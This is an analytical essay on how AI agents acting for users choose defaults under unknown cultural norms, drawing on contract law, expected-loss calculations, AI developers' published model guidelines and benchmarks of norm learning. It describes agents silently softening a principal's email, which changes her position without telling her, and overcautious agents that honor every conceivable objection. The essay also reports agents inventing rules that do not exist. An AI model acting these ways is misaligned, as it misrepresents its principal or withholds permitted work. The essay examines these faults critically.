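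A claim about a whole country deserves more scrutiny, but the agent has little reason to trust its own opinion over the user's. Leading models are poor at estimating how everyday norms differ between societies, and a user who describes her own community often knows better. Models already doubt such users too readily. When a true norm differed from what the CultureLens models would have said unprompted, and the prompt named no country, the models followed the true norm in only 61% to 67% of cases outside the English-speaking countries. At that rate, they would have disbelieved a user describing her own custom about a third of the time.

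If the buyer says Thais like blunt complaints, the agent can mention its doubt in one sentence and let her decide. If the agent found a claim on a web page, no one who knows the matter has vouched for it, so the agent should look for a second source before acting on it.

### Who should have priority

The argument for following the principal's norms is that the email goes out in her name, she knows the history, and she will answer for the result. An agent that turns "we won't pay" into "we hope to resolve the payment soon" has changed her position without telling her, and the supplier could reasonably start on the next order. People who expect plain speech may also read a tactful message as evasive.

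The buyer's firm has its strongest claim to set the norms on matters that bind it. Because the firm pays the invoice, the buyer cannot waive its rule that only the legal department may threaten to withhold payment. But few firms have a rule about tone. If hers has none, the agent should not invent one from a general impression of how companies write, since the firm chose the buyer to manage this relationship.

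Even an agent that cares only about the buyer's goals should consider the recipient's expectations, because the email succeeds only if he understands it as she means it. His expectations also matter because he is a third party who did not choose to deal with an agent. But the agent can meet his expectations only if it knows them. If it guesses from his country, it may write a very indirect email to a man who exchanges blunt English messages with foreign customers all week.

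Local norms matter a lot where local law applies or where bystanders bear the consequences, as when a guest walks through a Japanese home in outdoor shoes. They matter little in a private email, so two English colleagues in Bangkok have no reason to write to each other as Thais would.

These arguments apply to different parts of the same task, so an agent can often follow more than one party's norms. The buyer decides that the supplier must replace the batch, the firm decides who may threaten the supplier, and the supplier's expectations shape the wording. The agent could write an email that thanks the supplier for earlier orders, lists the defects, asks for replacements by a certain date and leaves payment to the legal department.

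This division fails when the buyer is being blunt on purpose, for instance because two polite reminders have had no effect. The agent cannot tell this from the instruction alone, so it can show her the softened draft with a line explaining what it changed, and offer to send her original wording without the threat about payment. Most of the students who watched an agent email a professor wanted a preview, so the extra step would probably not annoy her.

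## Rules for choosing a default when the background is unknown

The agent that wrote to the Thai supplier at least knew who the buyer was and where the supplier worked. An agent that gets the message "Send the client a thank-you gift today" may not know who the sender is or where the client works, but it still has to act, wait or ask. It could follow the most common norm or the strictest one, prefer actions that the sender can undo, set a default that prompts her to say what she wants, guess from whatever cues it has, or ask her. Each rule suits some requests and does harm in others. An agent can choose between them by weighing the harm of each possible mistake by its probability, but someone has to estimate both.

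### How courts fill gaps in contracts

Judges have long faced a similar problem when something happens that a contract does not cover and they have to decide what the parties owe each other. They use what lawyers call default rules, most of which the parties can replace by writing a different term into the contract.

One natural default is the term that most parties in the same position would have agreed on, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. It saves effort because only the minority have to write their own term. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would dislike, which they called a penalty default, to give that party a reason to raise the matter before signing.

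The standard example is an English case of 1854, Hadley v Baxendale. The owners of a mill sent a broken crankshaft away by carrier, and the carrier delivered it late, so the mill stood idle longer than necessary. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits because the owners had not told it the mill would stop without the shaft. Only the owners knew what a delay would cost. If silent customers bear such losses themselves, those with a lot at stake have a reason to tell the carrier, which can then take more care or charge more.

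Ayres and Gertner found a similar logic in American sales law. A court can fill in a reasonable price when a contract leaves one out, but it generally refuses to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. The parties can easily write down a number of tons, whereas a court would struggle to work out how many they had in mind.

Courts can also choose whether to apply one standard default to everybody or work out what the two firms in front of them would have wanted. Scott (1990), in *A Relational Theory of Default Rules for Commercial Contracts*, describes a group of scholars, including Ayres and Gertner, who challenged the general defaults that courts and legislatures were using and argued for more particularized ones.

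An agent's position differs from a court's in ways that affect how it can use these ideas. A court decides after a dispute has begun and hears from both sides. An agent has to choose before any dispute, based on a few words from one person, but it can often ask what she meant.

### The most common norm and the strictest one

Following the most common norm works when nearly everyone agrees and the rest lose little. For example, almost nobody will mind if an agent saves an edited document in its original format. A common default also helps users learn what to expect. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it spells out defaults partly because a model that worked out each answer from general principles would be harder to predict.

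It is less clear whose norms should count as common. The norm that most of an agent's users follow may be rare in the firm it is working for today, and a model that relies on its own sense of what is usual may lean toward its picture of the United States. Even an accurate count of how many people follow a norm leaves out how much each person could lose if the agent guesses wrong. Suppose nine offices in ten do not mind if an agent shares a spreadsheet through a link that anyone can open, but the tenth is a clinic whose spreadsheet lists patients. An agent that does not know which office it is working for should not share the link, even though most of them would not mind.

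An agent that followed the strictest plausible norm would protect the clinic, and the other nine offices would lose only the few seconds it takes to log in. Strictness is a good rule when the careful action barely inconveniences people who didn't need it. For example, an agent can remove internal comments from any user's document before it goes to a client, because hardly anyone wants a client to read them.

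The rule fails when norms require opposite things. The owner of the family business in the gift case would be ashamed to send nothing, while the ministry forbids its officials to accept anything. No choice satisfies both, so an agent can call one norm the strictest only by assuming that doing less is always safer.

The rule also depends on how broadly the agent interprets "plausible." Among millions of users, some will object to almost anything an agent could do, including writing to a client on a Saturday. An agent that honored every objection would finish very few tasks. It would probably also overestimate the number of objections, because the leading models Eriksson and colleagues tested rated everyday behavior as less acceptable than people did.

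### Actions that the sender can undo

An agent can often avoid choosing a norm by taking an action that leaves the decision to the user. It can edit a copy of a colleague's report, save an email as a draft, or put a gift hamper in the shop's basket and leave the user to pay. If the agent has guessed wrong, the user loses a minute. This is the most useful of the simple rules for serving a stranger because it works without any knowledge of the user's background.

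But some tasks can't be completed without a step that is hard to undo. A gift left in an online basket never reaches the client, and the sender wanted it to go out today. A shop may refund a hamper after delivery, but the client will still have had the embarrassment of explaining it to his employer. Other actions are harder to reverse than they look. An agent can cancel a meeting invitation, but 12 people may already have read its title.

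Keeping an option open can also cost money. Suppose a flight costs $300, or $360 if the traveler can get a full refund. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average only if she has more than a one-in-six chance of canceling, because 360 × (1 − 1/6) = 300. An agent that always bought the refundable ticket would waste money for most travelers, and some employers forbid the extra expense.

Being able to reverse an action also doesn't help if nobody looks at it in time. An agent that orders the hamper with a two-hour cancellation window, but reports this only in a log, has in practice sent it. The sender can use the window only if they know what the agent chose and when the window closes.

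### A default that makes the sender speak up

A penalty default for an agent could be a spending limit of zero. Unless the sender names an amount, the agent prepares everything else and spends nothing. Courts treat a missing quantity in a contract similarly, and for the same reason. The sender can type "up to $50" in a second, while the agent would have to estimate her budget from very little evidence. A penalty default works best when the sender has the information, can state it easily, and notices the gap before it does any harm.

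Carriers and regular shippers can learn the rule in Hadley and plan around it, but someone using an agent for the first time can't know that silence about money means no gift. If she closes the laptop and finds out the next morning, she has been penalized and the agent still didn't get the amount in time. The agent would have to make the missing amount obvious, for example by replying at once that the order is ready and needs an amount.

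The motive for silence also differs. A shipper may keep quiet because a carrier would charge more for an important delivery. A gift sender usually gains nothing by silence and may just not have noticed her own limits. She will therefore fill in a field for "maximum price", since she knows that gifts have prices. But she can't fill in a field the agent didn't think to include, such as whether the box may carry the firm's logo.

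In a few cases the sender does have something to hide, and contract scholars have shown that a penalty default may then fail to elicit the information it is meant to. A party with unusual stakes may prefer to accept the penalty and keep paying the ordinary price rather than reveal those stakes. Similarly, an employee who knows that her client is an official may leave this out because she expects the agent to refuse, and she may name a price all the more readily. The agent would then learn her budget but not the more important fact that the client is an official.

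### Fitting the default to the evidence

Tailoring a default means estimating what this particular person would want. It gives the best results of any rule when the evidence is good, as when the agent quotes prices in the currency of the company's account. The hard part is deciding which evidence deserves the most weight. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind American sales law, ranks four kinds of evidence about what an agreement means. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, with legal definitions from the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) and an equivalent for an agent.

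| Evidence | Meaning in the statute | Equivalent in the gift case |
|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the agreement states | "Spend at most $50" |
| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under this same agreement, which the other party knew about, could have objected to and accepted | She asked for a gift to each of ten clients, saw the first four and let the agent go on |
| Course of dealing | Conduct in the parties' earlier transactions that fairly gives them a common basis of understanding | She approved gifts of about $30 last year |
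| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people can expect others to observe it | Consultancies in her city send clients a card in December |

A court may apply the ranking only when it cannot reasonably read all four as consistent with one another. Suppose the sender writes "nothing too expensive" after a year of approving $60 hampers. The two are consistent if $60 is not expensive to her, so the agent can order another. If she writes "at most $50", no reasonable reading fits both, so her words take priority over her past approvals.

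In Nanakuli v. Shell, a dispute over asphalt, a price clause had to fit with trade custom. The contract set the price at Shell's posted price at the time of delivery, which would let Shell raise it at will. But sellers in that trade customarily gave buyers "price protection", holding the old price for work the buyers had already priced for their own customers. Shell had raised its prices only twice under the contract and had protected the buyer both times. According to Casebriefs, a site that summarizes court decisions for students, the jury could treat two occasions as a course of performance, although one would not have been enough. An agent could likewise avoid treating a single approval as standing permission.

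Other rules in the statute are also worth copying. Silence counts as acceptance only from someone who knew what was happening and had a chance to object, so if an agent records purchases where the sender never looks, her silence is not evidence that she approves. A party that relies on a trade custom must prove that it exists and give the other side fair notice. An agent that acts on a supposed custom could check it against a source and tell the sender. The custom of a place can govern the part of the work done there, which supports using the client's local habits for the delivery and the sender's for the budget.

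Under the statute, a trade custom is a regular practice in a place or line of business. A court may not fill a gap with assumptions about national character, such as that people from one country are thrifty. An agent that relied only on evidence of regular practices would avoid most of the stereotyping that inference from names can produce.

When the user is a stranger, however, the stronger kinds of evidence are missing. She has never used the agent before and has given it only seven words. That leaves trade custom, and the agent may not know her trade. Tailoring is therefore least reliable when the agent most needs a default, and a model that guesses at a culture's norms is relying on knowledge that has tested poorly.

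### Asking

Instead of guessing, an AI can ask the one person likely to know. In 2025, OpenAI advised its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This implies that an agent should ask only when a different answer would change what it does. For example, it need not ask about the sender's nationality if that would not change the order.

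Asking the user doesn't help if the answer comes too late or the user doesn't know it. Someone sending a client a gift, for example, may not know whether the client's employer allows it, and asking the client could spoil the surprise or put him in an awkward position. A question also interrupts a user who delegated the task to stop thinking about it.

### The gift case in numbers

Expected loss is the average harm of an action across the possible backgrounds, weighted by how probable each one is. It lets an agent compare the rules on one scale. The numbers that follow are invented to show the method. A loss of 0 means the sender gets what she would have chosen, and a loss of 20 means a serious embarrassment.

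Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the client expects a proper gift, a 30% chance that only a token is suitable, and a 20% chance that the client's employer bans gifts. It considers three actions.

| Action | Gift expected (0.5) | Token only (0.3) | Gifts banned (0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a $100 gift | 0 | 4 | 20 | 5.2 |
| Send a $20 token | 3 | 0 | 12 | 3.9 |
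| Send a written note | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3.1 |

For the $100 gift, the sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.2. The other rows are calculated the same way. An agent that acted on the most likely background would send the $100 gift, the worst of the three choices. The gift is exactly right half the time, but the one-in-five chance of a ban outweighs that benefit, because a ban is four times as bad as slightly disappointing a client who expected a present and got only a note.

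If the agent does not ask, the note is the best choice. An agent that follows the strictest norm, meaning it avoids the worst possible outcome, would also choose the note, because its largest loss is 5, compared with 12 for the token and 20 for the gift. The two methods agree only because of the particular numbers in this example.

Asking the sender can be better still. If she knows the answer and gives it carefully, the agent can match the action to the background, and the loss falls to zero in every column. A perfect answer therefore saves 3.1, the expected loss from sending the note, and the agent should ask if the question causes the sender a smaller loss than that. A quick message while she is at her desk might cause a loss of 0.5. If she has just boarded a long flight, waiting for her answer would miss the day she named. That might cause a loss of 4, in which case the agent should send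 the note.

The agent can get most of the benefit from a narrower question, "Is this client allowed to accept gifts?" If the answer is no, it sends the note and loses nothing. If the answer is yes, two backgrounds remain, and the $100 gift is the best choice because it loses only 4, and only if the client would have preferred a token. Before the agent asks, the expected loss of this plan is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the question removes 1.9 of the 3.1 without any discussion of price. It works because it concerns the background with the heaviest losses, even though that background is the least likely.

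### When a cue changes the probabilities

Now suppose the client's delivery address turns out to be a small family-owned shop. To use this cue, the agent needs to know how common such addresses are among clients of each background. Say 33% of clients who expect a gift have such an address, as do 40% of those who would find only a token suitable and 7.5% of those whose employers ban gifts.

Multiplying each figure by the earlier probability gives 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165, 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015. These add up to 0.30, the overall chance of seeing such an address. Dividing each by 0.30 gives the new probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05.

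| Action | Expected loss before the cue | Expected loss after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Send a $100 gift | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Send a $20 token | 3.9 | 2.25 |
| Send a written note | 3.1 | 3.55 |

The token is now the best choice, and the note has gone from best to worst. The losses have not changed, but a ban is now unlikely, so the note's coldness is more likely to do harm and its safety is less likely to matter. An agent that always followed the strictest plausible norm would still send the note, as long as it considered a 5% chance plausible.

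Acting on the most likely background is still a mistake, though a smaller one. The client expects a proper gift more than half the time, but a token gift has the lower expected loss because it is never badly wrong for a private client. A compromise can therefore be the best action even when the agent doesn't believe most people want it.

The cue also reduces the value of asking from 3.1 to 2.25. If a question would put a burden of 2.5 on the sender, perhaps because she is in a meeting, asking was worthwhile before the agent looked at the address but no longer is. Looking up a public fact about the client takes none of the sender's time, so the agent should do it before deciding whether to interrupt her.

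### Who sets the losses

The result depends largely on the losses chosen. If the client works under a rule like the $20 limit for US federal employees, the token might do almost no harm, and the 12 in the table would be far too high. With the original probabilities, the token beats the note if that figure is below 8, because at 8 the token's expected loss is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.1, the same as the note's.

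The agent also has to decide whose losses to count. If it counts only the sender's embarrassment, it ignores the official who has to report the parcel and perhaps answer questions about it. Counting his losses makes the note a better choice. The sender's employer might also face a legal risk that she hasn't thought about.

The companies that supply agents have interests too. An online shop would earn more if its agent gave a lot of weight to clients' disappointment at getting a note without a gift. A developer that feared bad publicity might set the loss for banned gifts so high that its agent treated every sender cautiously, including a family business whose customers would feel slighted. Either company could do this by changing a few numbers, without telling the agent to favor anyone.

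Developers could ask the public instead. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. A survey like this can show that most people would rather get a preview than a surprise, but it cannot supply the losses for one sender, because an average combines people who would laugh off a mistaken hamper with people who would lose a contract over it. The sender is better placed to set the most important losses herself, and could do so in ordinary words, for example by telling the agent never to risk offending this client.

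### Biased probabilities

The probabilities are at least as hard to get right. If the losses stay as in the first table and the other two backgrounds stay in a five-to-three ratio, the $100 gift is best when the chance of a ban is below about 4.5%, the token is best between 4.5% and 14%, and the note is best above that. To choose among them, an agent would have to know whether one client in 30, one in ten or one in five is subject to a ban. The surveys of everyday norms and gift-giving do not measure this.

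If the first set of probabilities is true and the agent uses the second, it sends the token and its expected loss is 3.9 instead of 3.1. If the second set is true and it uses the first, it sends the note and its expected loss is 3.55 instead of 2.25. With these numbers, excessive caution is the worse mistake. Different losses could reverse this, so an agent should test whether a plausible error in each probability would change its choice. If so, it has a good reason to ask.

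The table also includes only the backgrounds and actions that somebody thought of. For example, the client may have changed jobs last week, or the sender may have meant to buy the gift with her own money, and no column covers who pays. When an agent reports a loss as precisely as 2.25, the table can look more complete than it is.

### When nobody reads the question

The value of 3.1 for asking depends on the sender reading the question and answering it carefully. People often approve requests without reading them, and Yan's rule-writers approved most of the actions that went beyond their goals. This weakens the case for asking and affects how an agent should word a question.

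Suppose the sender reads half the questions she gets and approves the rest unread. If the agent writes, "I'm about to send a $100 gift. OK?", the expected loss is zero when she reads the message and 5.2 when she doesn't, for an average of 2.6. If it proposes the note instead, the average is 0.5 × 3.1 = 1.55. The agent should therefore propose the action it would take without an answer, and mention the alternatives.

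If she reads only a quarter of the questions, proposing the $100 gift has an expected loss of 0.75 × 5.2 = 3.9, which is worse than sending the note without asking. With these numbers, proposing the gift is safer only if she reads more than 40% of the questions, even without counting the interruption. A request for approval can thus make a bad outcome more likely while giving the agent a record that she agreed to it.

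Each question may be justified on its own, but 20 in a day can teach the sender to click without reading, even when one is about the government client. Asking about the greeting card therefore makes her read the next question less carefully, an effect that the expected-loss table for a single gift leaves out. A developer could account for it by giving the agent a limited number of questions per day, to use where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

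### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI replaced the August 2026 version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions do not cover a situation. The new version includes guidance for requests that leave the user's wishes unclear. The blogger thezvi, who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, interprets this to mean that a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

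A model can cover several possible meanings when it answers in words. If asked how formal a letter should be, for example, it can describe two versions. When it sends a client a gift, it has to choose between a hamper and just a card, so it can either ask or choose a safer option, such as the card.

OpenAI's user-level principles, unlike its guidelines, give way only to an explicit instruction. According to thezvi, the principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions used to be a fixed rule and is now at user level. These levels suggest that a model may adopt a warmer tone because of a stranger's phrasing, but should not infer from her phrasing or her country that she is relaxed about what it spends. In the new version of the London trip example, the model proposes a $4,000 budget cap and a 24-hour limit for the bookings, and may not exceed either even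 in the user's interest, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

In another example, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. She doesn't mention any allergies, but an old order confirmation in her email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant, mention the earlier order and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It counts both ignoring the email and silently adding the note as mistakes. thezvi finds the case odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order it. That is arguably more reason to ask, since the allergy might belong to someone else in the household. Asking also has the lower expected loss, because a wrong guess could be fatal and the question takes a few seconds.

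OpenAI has removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it argues that a model should adapt to each user's language, culture and individual preferences, using the user's feedback and context as evidence of those preferences. A stranger has given no feedback and little context, so the model's own habits probably affect its reply to her first message more than they did when OpenAI's guidance specified a style.

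The new version also adds a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the gift case, the agent's difficulty is that it does not know which norms are relevant. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not fully reflect the update, so users may not yet see the behavior it describes.

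The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also sets a default for strangers, which is to treat a user as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted adult member of the public unless other information is available. This default determines how far to believe her and what to help her with, but not which unspoken norms she follows, such as whether she would send a hamper or a card. To work out what she wants, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, consider the background standards she would not think to mention, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

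Anthropic's advice for longer tasks comes close to combining several of the rules. Because waiting for a person can take a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, while it keeps working. It should be more willing to stop before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. An agent following this advice could write the card, choose a gift, fill in the order, and message the sender to ask whether the client may accept presents, mentioning the shop's deadline for delivery today.

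## Learning a principal's norms by watching, asking and being corrected

An agent needs a default for a stranger only until it has seen enough of her choices. After a year of placing someone's orders, it should rely mostly on her past choices and hardly at all on what is usual in her country or trade. Judging how much two or three choices reveal is harder, though statisticians have a standard formula for it. Tests from late 2026 suggest that language models can pick up unstated norms from experience, but that they learn mainly by breaking them and often learn rules that don't exist.

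### From the group to the person

Suppose an agent pays restaurant bills for a principal in New York, where, let us assume, people tip 20% on average. On the first bill the agent sees, she leaves 16%. She may tip less than most people, or the service may have been slow that night. The formula combines the two sources of information:

estimate = w × (the person's observed average) + (1 − w) × (the group average)

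w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance in usual tips between people in the group, σ² is the variance in one person's tips from meal to meal, and n is the number of observations. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a variance of 4 means that tips typically lie about two percentage points from the mean.

If τ² and σ² are both 4, w is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 after one bill, and the agent should estimate 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 20 = 18%. After four bills that average 16%, w is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the estimate falls to 16.8%. With more bills, the group average soon matters very little, though its weight never reaches zero.

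How soon depends on how much people in the group differ. The table shows w when σ² stays at 4.

| Variance between people (τ²) | After 1 observation | After 4 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (people are much alike) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 16 (people differ widely) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Willingness to take risks varies far more within countries than between them, so an AI judging how much risk a traveler will accept should soon give her first few bookings more weight than her nationality. Where nearly everyone in a group follows the same custom, one odd observation of a member should change the AI's estimate much less.

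The formula can also account for an unreliable estimate of the group's norm. If the 20% is itself a guess that is typically off by two points, the agent should add the squared error, 4, to τ², which raises w after one bill from 0.5 to 0.67. Models estimate national norms poorly, so an agent that relies on such an estimate should shift to the person's own conduct sooner.

An explicit statement is an observation with almost no noise, so if the principal writes "I always leave 15%", w is immediately close to 1. The formula suits amounts and degrees, such as a tip or the warmth of an email, but not prohibitions. If she writes "never contact my boss", the agent should not average that with what other people allow. The observations must also be independent, so ten hampers that she ordered in one afternoon count as one observation if they came from a single decision.

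Language models don't reliably update in this way without training. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* had Gemma 2 models recommend flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer. The models did no better as they received more information. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu et al. (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate the predictions of a program that updates its estimates correctly. The models improved at the task and carried some of the skill over to other tasks.

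### Repeated encounters in five cultures

A norm of conduct usually shows only in how people react. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) introduces a test in which a model meets simulated people and has to work out norms that nobody explains. The test has 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia.

The model under test has a goal, such as getting someone's agreement, and the simulated person grants it only if the model follows the local norm. After at most four turns, a judge gives the model a reputation score of 1 if it followed the norm, 0 if it partly did, and −1 if it broke the norm. The researchers ran 50 scenarios per culture three times each, with six small open models as learners. They compared four methods:

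- the model alone;
- a prompt to reason about the situation and its norms at every turn;
- a memory that the model updates at every turn with guesses about the other person's beliefs and desires;
- a memory that the model updates after each encounter, when it reads the transcript and its score and writes down general norms.

The table shows average reputation scores for the largest learner in each family.

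| Model | Alone | Reasoning | Memory updated every turn | Notes after each encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Writing notes after each encounter worked best for all six models, perhaps because updating the notes at every turn gave too much weight to single remarks. Most of the improvement came by the second encounter. When Gemma continued for five encounters, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.35. The models scored highest in New Zealand and lowest in China and Japan.

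These gains come partly from practice on the same scenario, because a model that repeated a scenario always received its notes from it. On new scenarios, the notes raised Gemma's score by 0.12 and Qwen's by 0.06. The researchers also rewrote 15 norms so that prior knowledge would not help, for example by requiring respect for children instead of seniors. Notes raised Gemma's score on these from −0.42 to −0.03, which suggests that it learned something from the encounters but still broke the norms about as often as it followed them.

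The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 both played the simulated people and judged the encounters. Human checkers accepted 55 of the 60 judgments they sampled, so the scores are usable, but a real Japanese host might react differently from a simulated one. The learner also received a grade after every encounter, which an agent's principal seldom gives. No encounter lasted long enough for a relationship to develop.

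### A hidden rule in a café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary rules so that prior knowledge can't help. A newcomer enters a café, drawn as a grid, where there are five to nine other figures, and has to reach a counter or seat and then leave. A hidden rule might forbid the bottom door, allow movement only on even-numbered turns, or make the queue zigzag. A figure that breaks the rule can still complete its move, but a red X appears on it for one step, visible to everyone.

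The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and writes down its best guess as it goes. The researchers then fix that guess and test the newcomer in the same café and in an unfamiliar place such as a bank. It succeeds if it completes its task without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
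| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule doubled its success, so its main difficulty was finding the rule, not following it. This supports asking whenever someone can state the norm. The human figure covers 25 of the rules and shows that people can solve them, but it takes the best result for each rule, so it overstates how well a typical person would do.

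The models improved their guesses most after breaking the rule themselves, less after seeing others break it, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that figures must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over 56 steps, the others made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but the model dropped the guess only when it was penalized itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

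Part of this difference may come from the setup. According to the paper's appendix, the written prompt pointed out the newcomer's own penalties, while other figures' penalties appeared only as marks in the picture. The model's memory also covered only the last ten steps and a few earlier penalties, so it could not look back over all 173 moves. Training a small model on some rules raised its success on others of the same kind from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other figures' behavior.

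If agents in offices learn the same way, an agent given a year of colleagues' orders would learn little from them about the spending limit, and would discover the limit by exceeding it. Learning is also harder in an office than in the café, where every violation drew an immediate and visible penalty, the rules never changed, and the other figures followed a script.

### Copying habits that are not norms

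An agent that watches people can also learn too much. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026), a newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two other AI agents that enforce a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or replacing "and" with "drendal". If its message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." Following the norm gives the newcomer access to the others' reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over 50 questions.

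A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions largely failed to learn any of the 48 norms, even when a leading model powered it. The researchers then added a separate step in which a model edits each message to fit the norm. The simplest version showed the editing model transcripts of the others' discussions and asked it to match them, and messages then complied about 61% of the time. Compliance was highest for norms that only required adding something and lowest for those that required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice.

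Wynn and colleagues next gave the two established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, and the newcomer concluded that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents lengthy habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying the habits left less room for the answer. With the best editing model, both correct answers and compliance fell by more than half. Preschool children do better, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite, because they copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them.

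*NormGym* found less copying. It gave all the other figures a meaningless habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules the model had already mastered. The model never mistook the habit for the rule and still succeeded every time on six of them, although the habit confused it on the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol was stronger than most of the models Wynn and colleagues used, and a red X identifies the offending move much more clearly than "No response." does. But even Claude Opus 5 invented 43% of the separate rules in its final guesses.

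An agent does no harm by copying a colleague's email sign-off, but it could by copying one manager's habit of paying suppliers in advance. It can check whether a practice is a norm by looking for people who ignore it without consequences. If half the firm's managers never pay in advance and nobody objects, paying in advance is a habit rather than a norm.

None of the three studies includes a principal. In each, the learner acts for itself among simulated people or other programs, and every violation has a consequence. But when an agent working for one person breaks a norm, it may get no reaction, or a reaction to something else.

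### Mistakes made before learning

If agents learn norms mainly by violating them, the principal and the people she deals with suffer the consequences. When an agent sends a client the wrong hamper, learning from the mistake doesn't help that client.

Much of this loss is avoidable, because an agent learns as much about tone from a correction to a draft as from a correction to a sent email. The cautious default for a first contact therefore also helps the agent learn. Asking is also more valuable when the answer will apply again. In the gift example, asking was not worthwhile because it meant a loss of 4 for the sender, and a perfect answer would save only 3.1. If the same answer also settled a second gift to that client, it would save 6.2.

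This works only if the agent keeps what it learns. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a security analyst who tells an agent to check access policies before network settings, and has to repeat such corrections because the agent loses them between sessions. The paper proposes storing each correction with the situations it applies to and bringing it up when the agent faces one of them. *TellOnce* (2026) similarly turns corrections of coding agents into rules with a limited scope that the agent can revise later.

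The difficult part is knowing how widely a correction applies. If a principal calls a $60 client hamper "too expensive", she may mean for this client, for this quarter or always. An agent that takes the narrowest meaning will annoy her again, and one that takes the widest may send a token gift to her most important customer. She is already thinking about it, so this is a good moment to ask, "For this client, or for everyone?"

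### Memory carried from work to home

The same person may want different things in different parts of her life. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents can learn such differences. A model played four users with personalities taken from television characters, each for 99 sessions over four simulated months. Each user had 14 preferences about how an agent should behave, such as how much to explain and when to act without asking, and some differed between work and home. The users never stated these preferences outright but showed them through their reactions.

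Agents without memory chose the preferred behavior 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. An agent that kept written notes and read all of them before acting reached 59.2%. Three systems that searched a store of past conversations did no better than the agents without memory. In the cases the researchers examined closely, the system had stored the user's objection but the search failed to retrieve it.

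Notes made agents worse at handling preferences that differed between work and home. Agents with notes were right in both settings only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory. In 26.9% of these pairs of preferences, the agents with notes applied the preference from one setting in the other. For example, when one user asked in a personal session for one task at a time, the agent recorded this as a general rule and followed it at work.

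Simulated users may react more consistently than people do, but real users report the same problem. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) found that when someone mentioned a need for one task, the assistant could treat it as permanent and apply it to every task. Participants kept separate accounts, invented personas and checked what the assistant had stored about them. The most technically skilled participants did this most, so people who lack those skills are probably less well protected.

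*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that an assistant keep separate memories for separate areas of life and get explicit consent before using one area's memory in another. That protects privacy, but full separation would make a principal teach the agent everything twice. Among the simulated users, the preference was the same at work and at home in 38 of the 56 user-preference pairs.

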